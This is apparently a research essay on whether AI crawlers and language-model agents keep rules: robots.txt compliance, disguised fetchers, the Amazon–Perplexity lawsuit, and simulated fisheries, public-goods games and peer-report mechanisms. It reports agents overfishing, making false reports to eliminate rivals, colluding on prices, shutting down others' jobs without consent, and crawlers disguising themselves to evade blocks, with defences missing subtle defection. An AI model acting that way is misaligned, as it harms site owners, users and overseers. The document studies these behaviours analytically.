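Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page fetches. Chen and colleagues saw no requests for the file from ChatGPT-User or from xAI's fetcher, which posed as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour the file. But both test sites allowed all crawlers to fetch every page, so the test could not detect a service fetching a forbidden page. A fetcher that never requests the file could also still obey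 it by using a copy obtained another way.

ChatGPT-User did request robots.txt in earlier tests. It obeyed the full ban in Kim and colleagues' study, and Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that the crawler read the file and stopped when the file barred it. OpenAI may have changed its practice since then, or ChatGPT and the API may work differently.

A service that obeys one of a site's instructions may ignore others. A server with a temporary fault can specify how long to wait before retrying, but none of the services waited as asked. Their effect on the server still varied. When it returned a general error, Claude-User gave up after one request, ChatGPT-User sent three to eight, and xAI's fetcher sent several at once.

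### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

After customers complained that Perplexity could still read pages they had closed to it, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had listed. It barred all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers at the network level. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare published its accusation on 4 August 2025.

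According to Cloudflare, Perplexity first crawled under its declared name. When blocked, it switched to a user agent that imitated Chrome on a Mac, and it kept changing its network addresses. Cloudflare estimated this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million under the declared name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified crawlers and added rules to block the hidden crawler, including for customers on free plans.

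Perplexity replied that the visits came from assistants answering users' questions, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. It also alleged that Cloudflare had wrongly counted up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers for AI agents, as Perplexity's. It argued that a company unable to tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which traffic is legitimate.

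If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's estimate of the hidden traffic could be far too high, but that would not explain how Perplexity could describe new sites that had barred it. The argument about users would explain it, but depends on treating robots.txt as irrelevant when a person has asked for the page. Kim and colleagues, who had no product to sell, collected their data before the dispute. In that data, PerplexityBot scored 0.20 under the full ban, though Perplexity had not promised to obey robots.txt.

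### Amazon's suit over a shopping agent

The second dispute is about a direct instruction to stay out. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that such products could not enter its store, repeated this afterward, and sued in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of having "purposely configured" the software not to identify the agent. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. Amazon also sells AI agents, so it has a stake in the outcome.

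In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon's store, but an appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August. Smith (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, placed Perplexity's decision not to identify Comet in its user agent string "at the core of the dispute", because identifying it would have let Amazon block it. Amazon had relied on laws against computer hacking, which punish unauthorized access. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, which returns instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the store, with the assistant as a tool.

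The ruling left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and whether the answer would change if a developer had more control over its agent. Amazon can still restrict its own customers through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Yona (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). The case continues without an order keeping the assistant out.

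### Stronger controls and their costs

Site owners have a reason to restrict even crawlers that obey robots.txt, because an AI summary can use a site's content without sending it a visitor. *terms.txt* cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits that did not. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of the visits that showed one.

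Many site owners now let the companies that run their sites decide whether to block crawlers. Cloudflare announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default, and a month later it reported that more than 2.5 million websites had used its tools to refuse AI training completely. Cloudflare has an interest in publicizing that figure because it promotes the tools. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that one large network has since begun to block agents by default on pages with advertisements, if the site is new to the network. Individual artists and writers want such controls, but few have installed the stronger ones, which work at the network level.

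A ban can also hurt the site that imposes it. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of the crawler traffic that analysts could classify comes from crawlers with several purposes, such as search and training. If an owner blocks one of these crawlers to keep pages out of training, the site may also disappear from search results.

Each new ban keeps an obedient crawler from pages that a disguised rival can still try to fetch. Kim and colleagues report a concern that tighter bans could lower the quality of open training datasets, which small developers and researchers also use. Disguised crawlers also affect ordinary visitors. If crawlers imitate Chrome on a Mac, a site that wants to stop them has to test real users of Chrome on a Mac, often with a puzzle that slows them down and that AI can increasingly solve.

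Sites could instead charge for each fetch, so that obedient crawlers can buy pages they would otherwise lose. Chen and colleagues point out that a site would receive one payment without knowing how many answers the page was used for. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question, sometimes a day or more later.

Another approach is to replace the user agent with proof of identity. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, a crawler signs its requests cryptographically, which makes it much harder to impersonate. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in August 2025. For now, signing can be a disadvantage, because a crawler that identifies itself is the easiest to block. This could change if sites admitted signed crawlers and refused unsigned ones. That is practical only if most of the crawlers that sites want to admit sign their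 requests, so each developer's gain from signing would depend on how many others sign.

### Does one breach lead to others?

Site owners and network companies, rather than other crawlers, punish a crawler that ignores robots.txt. This differs from the basic tipping model, in which compliant agents punish violators. One crawler's breach can therefore affect another's incentives only through the responses of site owners and network companies or through competition for users.

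A rough calculation shows how the owners' response can work in either direction. Suppose that robots.txt closes a share s of all useful pages, and that network blocks protect a share h of the closed pages even against a disguised crawler. A developer that ignores the file gets caught with probability q, and then loses a share r of the pages that were open to it. Ignoring the file brings in more pages if

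s(1 − h) > q·r·(1 − s).

With q and r both at 20 percent, three invented cases give these results, as shares of all useful pages:

| Closed by robots.txt (s) | Closed pages with a working block (h) | Gain from ignoring the file | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 50% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 95% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

If owners respond to breaches only by adding bans, they increase the gain from the next breach and penalize the developers that comply. Complying brings in more pages than breaching only once owners add blocks that work. Other developers' breaches can therefore weaken or strengthen a developer's reason to comply, depending on how owners respond. This calculation leaves out reputation and legal risk, which may explain why some large developers keep promises that reduce the number of pages they collect.

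The evidence that breaches spread is weak. The strongest candidate for such a case is ChatGPT-User, which obeyed robots.txt in two tests in 2025 but did not request it in the 2026 test. Between the 2025 and 2026 tests, Perplexity publicly argued that fetching a page for a person is different from crawling, and OpenAI's documentation takes much the same position. But OpenAI could have reached that position independently, and Anthropic's fetcher still reads robots.txt even though Anthropic faces the same competition.

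Meta's shopping agent, Muse, is a second candidate. It launched in September 2026, soon after Perplexity won on appeal. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself either, and says Meta refused a request to remove Amazon's store from the agent. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Meta may have taken the ruling as permission, but no public evidence shows that it did, and Meta did not answer reporters' questions about the block.

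None of the compliance studies measures how one developer responds to another. Kim and colleagues changed the instructions on a site, and Chen and colleagues compared services at about the same time, but neither varied how many other crawlers obeyed. Comparing the two studies' results over time is risky because they tested different products on different sites. To detect imitation, researchers would have to follow the same crawlers on the same sites before and after a rival's breach became public, while keeping the robots.txt files and blocks constant.

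## Language-model agents sharing a fishery

In a simulation, researchers can add one rule-breaking language-model agent, hold everything else constant and watch how the other agents respond, which nobody can do with crawlers and their developers on the real web. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish the same lake.

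The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, then fish at the same time. The agents then see what each one took and discuss it in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. GovSim doesn't set this limit, so the agents have to agree on one, and any of them can then exceed it. If one agent takes an eleventh ton, the remaining 49 tons double to 98, so the group must catch 48 tons instead of 50 the next month to refill the lake. If all five share this cut equally, the overfisher loses 0.4 tons of its extra ton and keeps 0.6, while each of the others loses 0.4. If all five take an extra ton,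 each gains 1 ton and then loses 2. The lake is therefore a social dilemma. GovSim also has no fines, so an agent can punish an overfisher only by criticizing it or by overfishing in return, which hurts everyone.

### From early models to current ones

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested language models on the fishery and on two equivalent resources, a pasture and a river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7 percent and GPT-4-turbo with 40 percent. Most models never did, and the smaller ones usually used up the resource in the first month.

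Much of this looks like poor foresight rather than greed. When the researchers asked models how much to harvest without any group discussion, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

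Newer models are better at sustaining the fishery. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), groups of four cooperative agents running on GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5-mini kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run. Success rates are lower in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), where the game is harder because each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month to stay in it. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the stock lasted 12 months in 72.5 percent of runs, and in 52.5 percent of runs it did so without any agent starving.

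Rehm also let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. The two figures then rose to 85 and 75 percent, although neither rise is statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. The simulation carried out approved laws automatically, so no agent had to sacrifice anything to enforce them.

### One defector in a group of four

Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one agent in each group of four uncooperative through its instructions. Before a run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted five month-by-month plans for a particular kind of bad behaviour. It discarded any that broke the rules of the game and picked the one that scored best on criteria such as profit, persuasiveness and how hard it would be to detect. It then revised the plan after every month, and the agent received the current version as its persona. The results were:

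| Model | Runs lasting 12 months, all cooperative | Average months | Runs lasting 12 months, one defector | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 10.0 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 6.7 | 20% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 8.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 |

According to the paper's summary, cooperative agents survive all 12 rounds, but the fishery collapses within 1 to 7 rounds once one agent is uncooperative. The claim about cooperative agents holds only for the two GPT models. Mistral 7B agents ruined the lake in a month even without an uncooperative agent among them.

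The defectors behaved in six different ways. They destroyed the lake fastest when they were openly greedy or were the first to grab a large share, and more slowly when they made false promises. Groups lasted longest with a defector assigned to punish, because it overfished only if someone else did. In one plan, this agent warned that it would take 40 tons every month if anyone ever exceeded 8 tons. After another agent took 15, it carried out the threat from month 7 onward. Like Kandori's contagion strategy, such a threat protects the lake only as long as nobody exceeds the limit.

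The defectors probably caught less than they would have by cooperating. If three agents take 10 tons a month each and a greedy one takes 25, the lake runs out of fish in the fourth month and the greedy agent ends up with about 83 tons, compared with the 120 that every agent caught in the cooperative GPT runs. The published averages for GPT-4.1-mini also imply that even the agent with the largest catch took roughly 105 tons at most. The defectors were instructed to overfish, so the experiment measures the damage from defection but not how tempted agents are to defect.

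A developer who wanted more fish would build a subtler agent. If four agents each take 10 tons a month, 10 tons of the sustainable catch go unused, so one of them could take 20 tons a month without shrinking the stock. It would catch 240 tons over the year, and the others could object only that this was unfair. Subtle defection may also be hard to spot. In the version published in March 2026, Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that defences based on language models detected some of the six behaviours but largely missed others.

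A group can sometimes persuade a defector to take less by talking to it. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months, and told it to maximize its own profit without regard for the others. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others discussed the limit with it. Overall, though, survival fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent and the average catch almost halved.

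### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each joined a group and decided how much of a 20-token allowance to put into its pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group also had 20 tokens to spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

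If all seven join the same group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or 0.23, to the agent that gave it. An agent therefore gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. That small expense is enough to deter free-riding, but each punisher would still do better by leaving the punishment to the others.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less |
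|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The first four are ordinary models, and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models contributed less, and most chose the sanctioning group less often. The medium setting of o3-mini was an exception, since it always chose the sanctioning group and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini each come from a single run.

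People who played the original version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and almost all of them had moved to the sanctioning group by the end. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Rewards worked in groups of seven agents that were mostly willing to contribute anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem on public goods suggests that rewards would fail in a large group with some committed free riders.

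In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado independently found the same pattern. They compared reasoning and ordinary models from five families, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, in three games about cooperation and three about punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and punished norm violations less.

This contrast may no longer separate current models. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Defection is the equilibrium in many such games, so this result is weak evidence of how the models behave when a partner can respond. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate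 ones. Reasoning can also help a group. When Rehm's lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent.

A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size. Its agents often punished the most conspicuous contributors, even in the first round, when there was nothing yet to retaliate against. The simulated foragers that learned to punish berry-eaters also fired at the wrong neighbours at first, but they improved with practice. Language models with fixed weights would have to correct such mistakes using the text they receive during the game.

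Results like these can also depend on details that should not matter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that one model's cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 58 percentage points when the two actions were listed in the opposite order.

Agents can also be reluctant to punish someone severely when they can identify that agent. Rehm's agents often proposed laws that removed a member from the fishery, usually so that there would be fewer members to feed. When the preview shown to voters named the agent to be removed, only 1.6 percent of these laws passed. Rehm then held repeated votes on one such law, varying only the timing of the removal. Approval was 8.3 percent when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 54.7 percent when the removal lay in the future and the preview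 named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had understood the law. A group like this might adopt a harsh penalty in general terms that its members would not have voted to impose on any particular agent.

### When the pressure ends

Agents would need much less enforcement if they kept complying after it stopped. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies of language-model societies never withdrew enforcement partway through to see whether compliance recovered. They simulate a small town with traffic lights, officers and occasional fires.

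Before acting, each agent scores its situation on five factors: the risk of being caught, what others are doing, what others think is right, the benefit of breaking the rule, and whether breaking it would be legitimate. Breaking the rule is legitimate only if it is necessary and minimal and there is no lawful alternative. If the legitimacy score is below a threshold derived from the agent's personality, its instructions require it to comply, regardless of the other four scores.

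Yehia and colleagues report that these agents ran red lights to escape a fire, obeyed officers even when they had good reason not to, and mostly ignored scripted jaywalkers. They obeyed the lights again after the fire. In the paper's example, an agent gives crossing on red a legitimacy score of 78 during the fire and 18 at the same junction the next day.

This shows that a justified breach need not turn into a habit. It is weaker evidence about what happens when enforcement is withdrawn, because the recovery test ended the emergency instead. The design also largely determines the result, because an agent that may not break a rule for convenience was never deterred by the risk of being caught and has no reason to start breaking rules when the officer leaves. Agents without the legitimacy check failed in much the same ways as ordinary ones, so a developer could undo this kind of compliance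 by deleting a few lines of instructions.

### When prosocial agents do better

Compliance that survives without officers can also come from what an agent values. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, model a prosocial agent as one that maximizes

its own payoff + λ × the group's total payoff,

where λ is zero for a self-interested agent. In the fishery, an eleventh ton gains the overfisher 0.6 tons overall and costs the group as a whole 1 ton. An agent therefore leaves that ton in the lake if λ is above 0.6, even if nobody is watching.

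A contract with penalties could achieve the same result if it specifies the right catch. Suppose the fish double in good months but increase by only half in bad ones, and the agents can tell which kind of month it is, but the contract's limit can't depend on it. From a full lake, the sustainable catch is 50 tons in a good month and 33 in a bad one. A 50-ton limit lets self-interested agents overfish in bad months, while a 33-ton limit prevents them from taking the full sustainable catch in good ones. Under the 50-ton limit, sufficiently prosocial agents would take only 33 tons in bad months.

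Huang and colleagues' theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the contract treats different states of the world alike and that, in a non-negligible share of those states, the best outcome is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. Let W* be the highest total payoff possible in a given state, and W(M) the highest total in any equilibrium among self-interested agents under a contract M. Then the average of W* − W(M) is positive for every available contract, while agents with a high enough λ have an equilibrium that reaches W*.

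That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the result's importance depends on how often real settings meet it. Huang and colleagues argue that they usually do, because nobody can foresee and verify every contingency. The result does not apply if a contract can distinguish all the relevant states or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome.

They tested the idea in GovSim with several models and types of contract. In every combination, prosocial agents caught more in total, sustained the resource more often and overused it less than selfish agents did. Contracts also helped, but did not eliminate the difference between prosocial and selfish agents.

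Tewolde starts from the opposite end. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues that the designer of an open platform cannot assume that every participant has received the same moral instructions. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average score of six models was:

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection favoured the better earners |
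|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's own record visible | 0.32 | – |
| Same partners repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Delegation to a mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These contracts can depend on everything the players do, so the high scores do not contradict the theorem. Huang and colleagues accept that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless the prosocial agents can verify whom they are dealing with. A developer who sets λ to zero while everyone else keeps it high benefits from their restraint and can take the eleventh ton.

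### Copies that defect together

Another weakness of giving every agent the same good disposition is that copies of one model tend to change their behavior together. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

A rough calculation shows how such conformity would affect the lake. Suppose each of five agents has a 5 percent chance per month of taking 20 tons instead of 10. If one does, 40 tons remain, which double to 80, and the group can refill the lake by catching 30 tons the next month. If all five do so in the same month, the lake is empty. The chance of this happening within a year is about 4 in a million if the agents decide independently, but 46 percent if they are copies that always decide alike, even though each agent is as likely to overfish as before. When copies overfish, there is also no other agent left to object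 or punish them.

Conformity can also sustain a rule, even a harmful one. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Agents that know they are alike might reason that the others will make the same choice they do, and so cooperate. Tewolde reports that language models cooperate more when told that their partner is similar to them. But an arbitrary similarity score has about the same effect as one based on a meaningful comparison, so a developer could presumably exploit such agents by faking a score.

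### One agent for each user

Developers usually build an agent to serve its own user, not the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent, and teams that could not communicate achieved 7 percent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 percent, respectively.

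GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. This interference does not explain the poor results, because runs with it usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A bigger problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16 members, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. No agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most.

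The researchers then added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, and teams of four and eight users outperformed the single coordinator. In another setting, a fully booked clinic, giving every agent more precise instructions raised the rate of successful bookings with Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. These agents needed a procedure more than a stronger concern for one another. Huang and colleagues prove that prosocial agents have a good equilibrium available, but a team still has to find it.

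### Cooperation without a norm

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that a group of agents can keep the lake full without having developed a norm, since the same behaviour could come from shared expectations, from each agent's calculation of its own advantage, or from imitation. They count a behaviour as a norm only if the group's members also hold beliefs about what others typically do and what one ought to do.

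To measure these beliefs, they had 12 agents play a public-goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, they privately asked every agent which contribution was typical and which was acceptable. Agreement grew on both questions but remained weaker on what was acceptable. Agents that had contributed less than they considered acceptable tended to give more in the next round, as one would expect if the belief influenced them. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear effect of this kind, and in a quarter of cases it named no acceptable amount.

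Asking the agents about their norms also changed how they behaved. The agents saw their earlier replies when they next chose how much to contribute, and contributions rose by about 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10 in all four models. Group discussion and letting agents avoid poor contributors had less consistent effects. The main results come from small, older models, but any study that asks agents about their norms could change their behavior in the same way.

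Other experiments support the objection. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, 24 agents had to settle on one of ten names, and they seemed to form conventions without negotiating. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Much of the apparent convention had come from a shared tendency to pick the name at the same position in the list.

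Sustaining the fishery does not require a norm either. *Kant-Q* (2026) trained simple learners without language on GovSim's lake by trial and error. They sustained the fishery for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons each, close to the maximum of 120, although they shared the fish unequally. This restraint depends on how much the agents value later catches, so it could disappear if they expected the fishery to close next month. Agents that held back because they thought overfishing was wrong might keep to the limit even then, but a survival rate measured over 12 ordinary months does not distinguish the two groups.

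## Peer reports and published penalties for language-model agents

The basic simulated fishery has no formal penalties. A platform that hosts agents from many developers could remove offenders that other agents report. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this idea in three simulated competitions. Agents in Axelrod's norms game punish too little because punishing lowers their own score, but filing a report has no such effect, so the danger here is that agents punish too much.

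### Three competitions

Each competition lasts up to 15 rounds. In the marketing competition, 16 to 64 agents write advertisements, and an agent's score is the number of simulated users, out of 64, who like its post best. In the chatbot competition, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The fishing competition adapts GovSim for 4 to 20 agents, and an agent's score is the number of fish it catches, up to 100 a round. The rules come from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Any agent can report another by naming it and giving a reason, and the other agents don't learn who filed the report.

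Half of the agents in each run were compliant. Ye and Steinhardt made the other half non-compliant by fine-tuning an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples didn't involve competitors or reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly. In other runs, they used prompts instead of fine-tuning. The mildest instruction was to win at all costs, and the most explicit was to get rivals removed by reporting them.

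### Why instant removal fails

The simplest mechanism removes every agent that anyone reports. The fine-tuned agents soon used it against their rivals. One decided to report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". With 16 agents in the marketing game, an average post gets at most 4 votes. Removing one agent raises this maximum only to 4.27, but agents face no penalty for false reports.

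Ye and Steinhardt measure how well a mechanism separates agents that broke a rule during the run from agents that never did. If the removed shares of both groups grow in proportion, a score of 2 means the mechanism removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents, and a score of 1 means it does no better than chance. Instant removal scored 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 in the chatbot competition, so it removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. It scored 3.14 in fishing.

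The fine-tuned agents filed fewer false reports in fishing than in marketing, perhaps partly because they had less to gain from removing a rival. A marketing agent's votes pass to its rivals as soon as it is gone, but a fishing agent can take no more than 100 fish whether or not a rival is there. Real offences are also easy to find in fishing, because every agent sees what the others caught. A language model that judged the transcripts afterwards found violations by 70 percent of the fishing agents and 38 percent of the marketing agents, so even a careless report was more likely to be true in fishing.

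This advantage depended on how the agents were made. When a prompt told the non-compliant agents to win at all costs, instant removal scored only 0.81 in fishing, meaning it removed compliant agents faster than violators. Indiscriminate reports from prompted agents could eliminate most agents in the fishery within three rounds.

### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt tried four improvements. In the first, called Checked, a very small language model reads the target's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The mechanism removes the target only if this model finds a clear violation. The model must check every report, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round.

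Backfire adds the penalty of removing any agent whose report fails the check. This stops repeated lying, but it also removes honest agents that misread a rule or whose correct reports the small model wrongly rejects.

RepVote instead keeps a reliability score for each agent. If v of its reports have passed the check and f have failed, the score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

which starts at 2/3. A report adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the target, and the mechanism runs a check only when this total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while a known liar needs support from others or has to repeat the accusation. A failed report never removes the agent that filed it.

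An agent can still get away with lying under RepVote by filing two true reports for every false one, which keeps its score at 2/3. EscRepVote closes this gap by making each false report count more than the last. The first adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so the score becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Suppose that an agent lies once, files two true reports, lies again, and continues in this way, and that the mechanism checks every report:

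| True reports | False reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

Under RepVote, an agent needs two true reports to offset each false one, while under EscRepVote it needs six for the first false report, twelve for the second and eighteen for the third. An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its score at or above 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote.

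Because this penalty never expires, it eventually silences honest agents too. If one in ten of an agent's reports fails the check, its score is 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. This has little effect in a 15-round game, but a permanent platform would need a way for old penalties to expire.

### How well the mechanisms work

With fine-tuned agents, the scores averaged over eight runs were:

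| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of 12 cases, which paired each of three competitions with each of four kinds of non-compliant agent. It usually needed less checking than Checked because it stops acting on lone reports from known liars.

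Backfire did best against agents whose prompt explicitly told them to abuse reports, because they filed so many false reports that they were removed. It did much worse when honest mistakes mattered more. In marketing, with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire removed about twice as large a share of compliant agents as EscRepVote did.

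The exact ranking is uncertain. With the same settings, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in marketing over eight runs and 3.40 over four, a larger difference than the one between EscRepVote and RepVote in the table. There is stronger evidence that checking reports works better than acting on them immediately, since this advantage appears with nearly every kind of agent.

The scores also depend on GPT-5-mini's judgement of which agents had broken a rule. It caught only 76 to 80 percent of the violators that a stronger model found in a more thorough review. In fishing, the stronger model found violations by 335 of 480 agents, which must include many of the agents trained to behave.

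In pilot runs of the chatbot competition, compliant agents overlooked obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt therefore reminded every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning the two together may have suggested to agents that reporting was a way to climb. The marketing agents misused reports too, so the reminder can't explain the whole problem. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) addresses the shortage of true reports. It gives agents a reason to watch for violations, using an idea from systems in which participants pay one another in artificial currency.

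Every agent in the experiments is one of two types, and none changes type in response to removals. The results therefore show which agents a mechanism removes, but not whether a developer would earn more by deploying a compliant agent. A developer might also replace a discredited agent with a new one, whose score would start again at 2/3. Developers could also have several agents accuse the same rival, a case the analysis of reliability scores does not cover. Some non-compliant agents in the experiments did privately ask others to report a third agent.

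### A published schedule of sanctions

Peer reports are unnecessary when a program can detect breaches from public data. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on a simulated market. Two firms run by language models sell the same two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply than the other. In every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and a larger total supply lowers the price. The firms cannot talk to each other, but both can earn more if each leaves one product to the other.

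Suppose, as in the earlier experiment on which the study builds, that two firms can each make two products, at 40 a unit for the firm's cheaper product and 50 for the other. The cheaper product is different for each firm, and each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity sold. At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms sell both products and earn 1,444 each. If each sells only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 a unit instead of 63. A firm that then also sells 20 units of its rival's product gains 200 but reduces the rival's profit by 600. Dividing the market is therefore a form of cooperation between the firms, which the rule against it is meant to stop.

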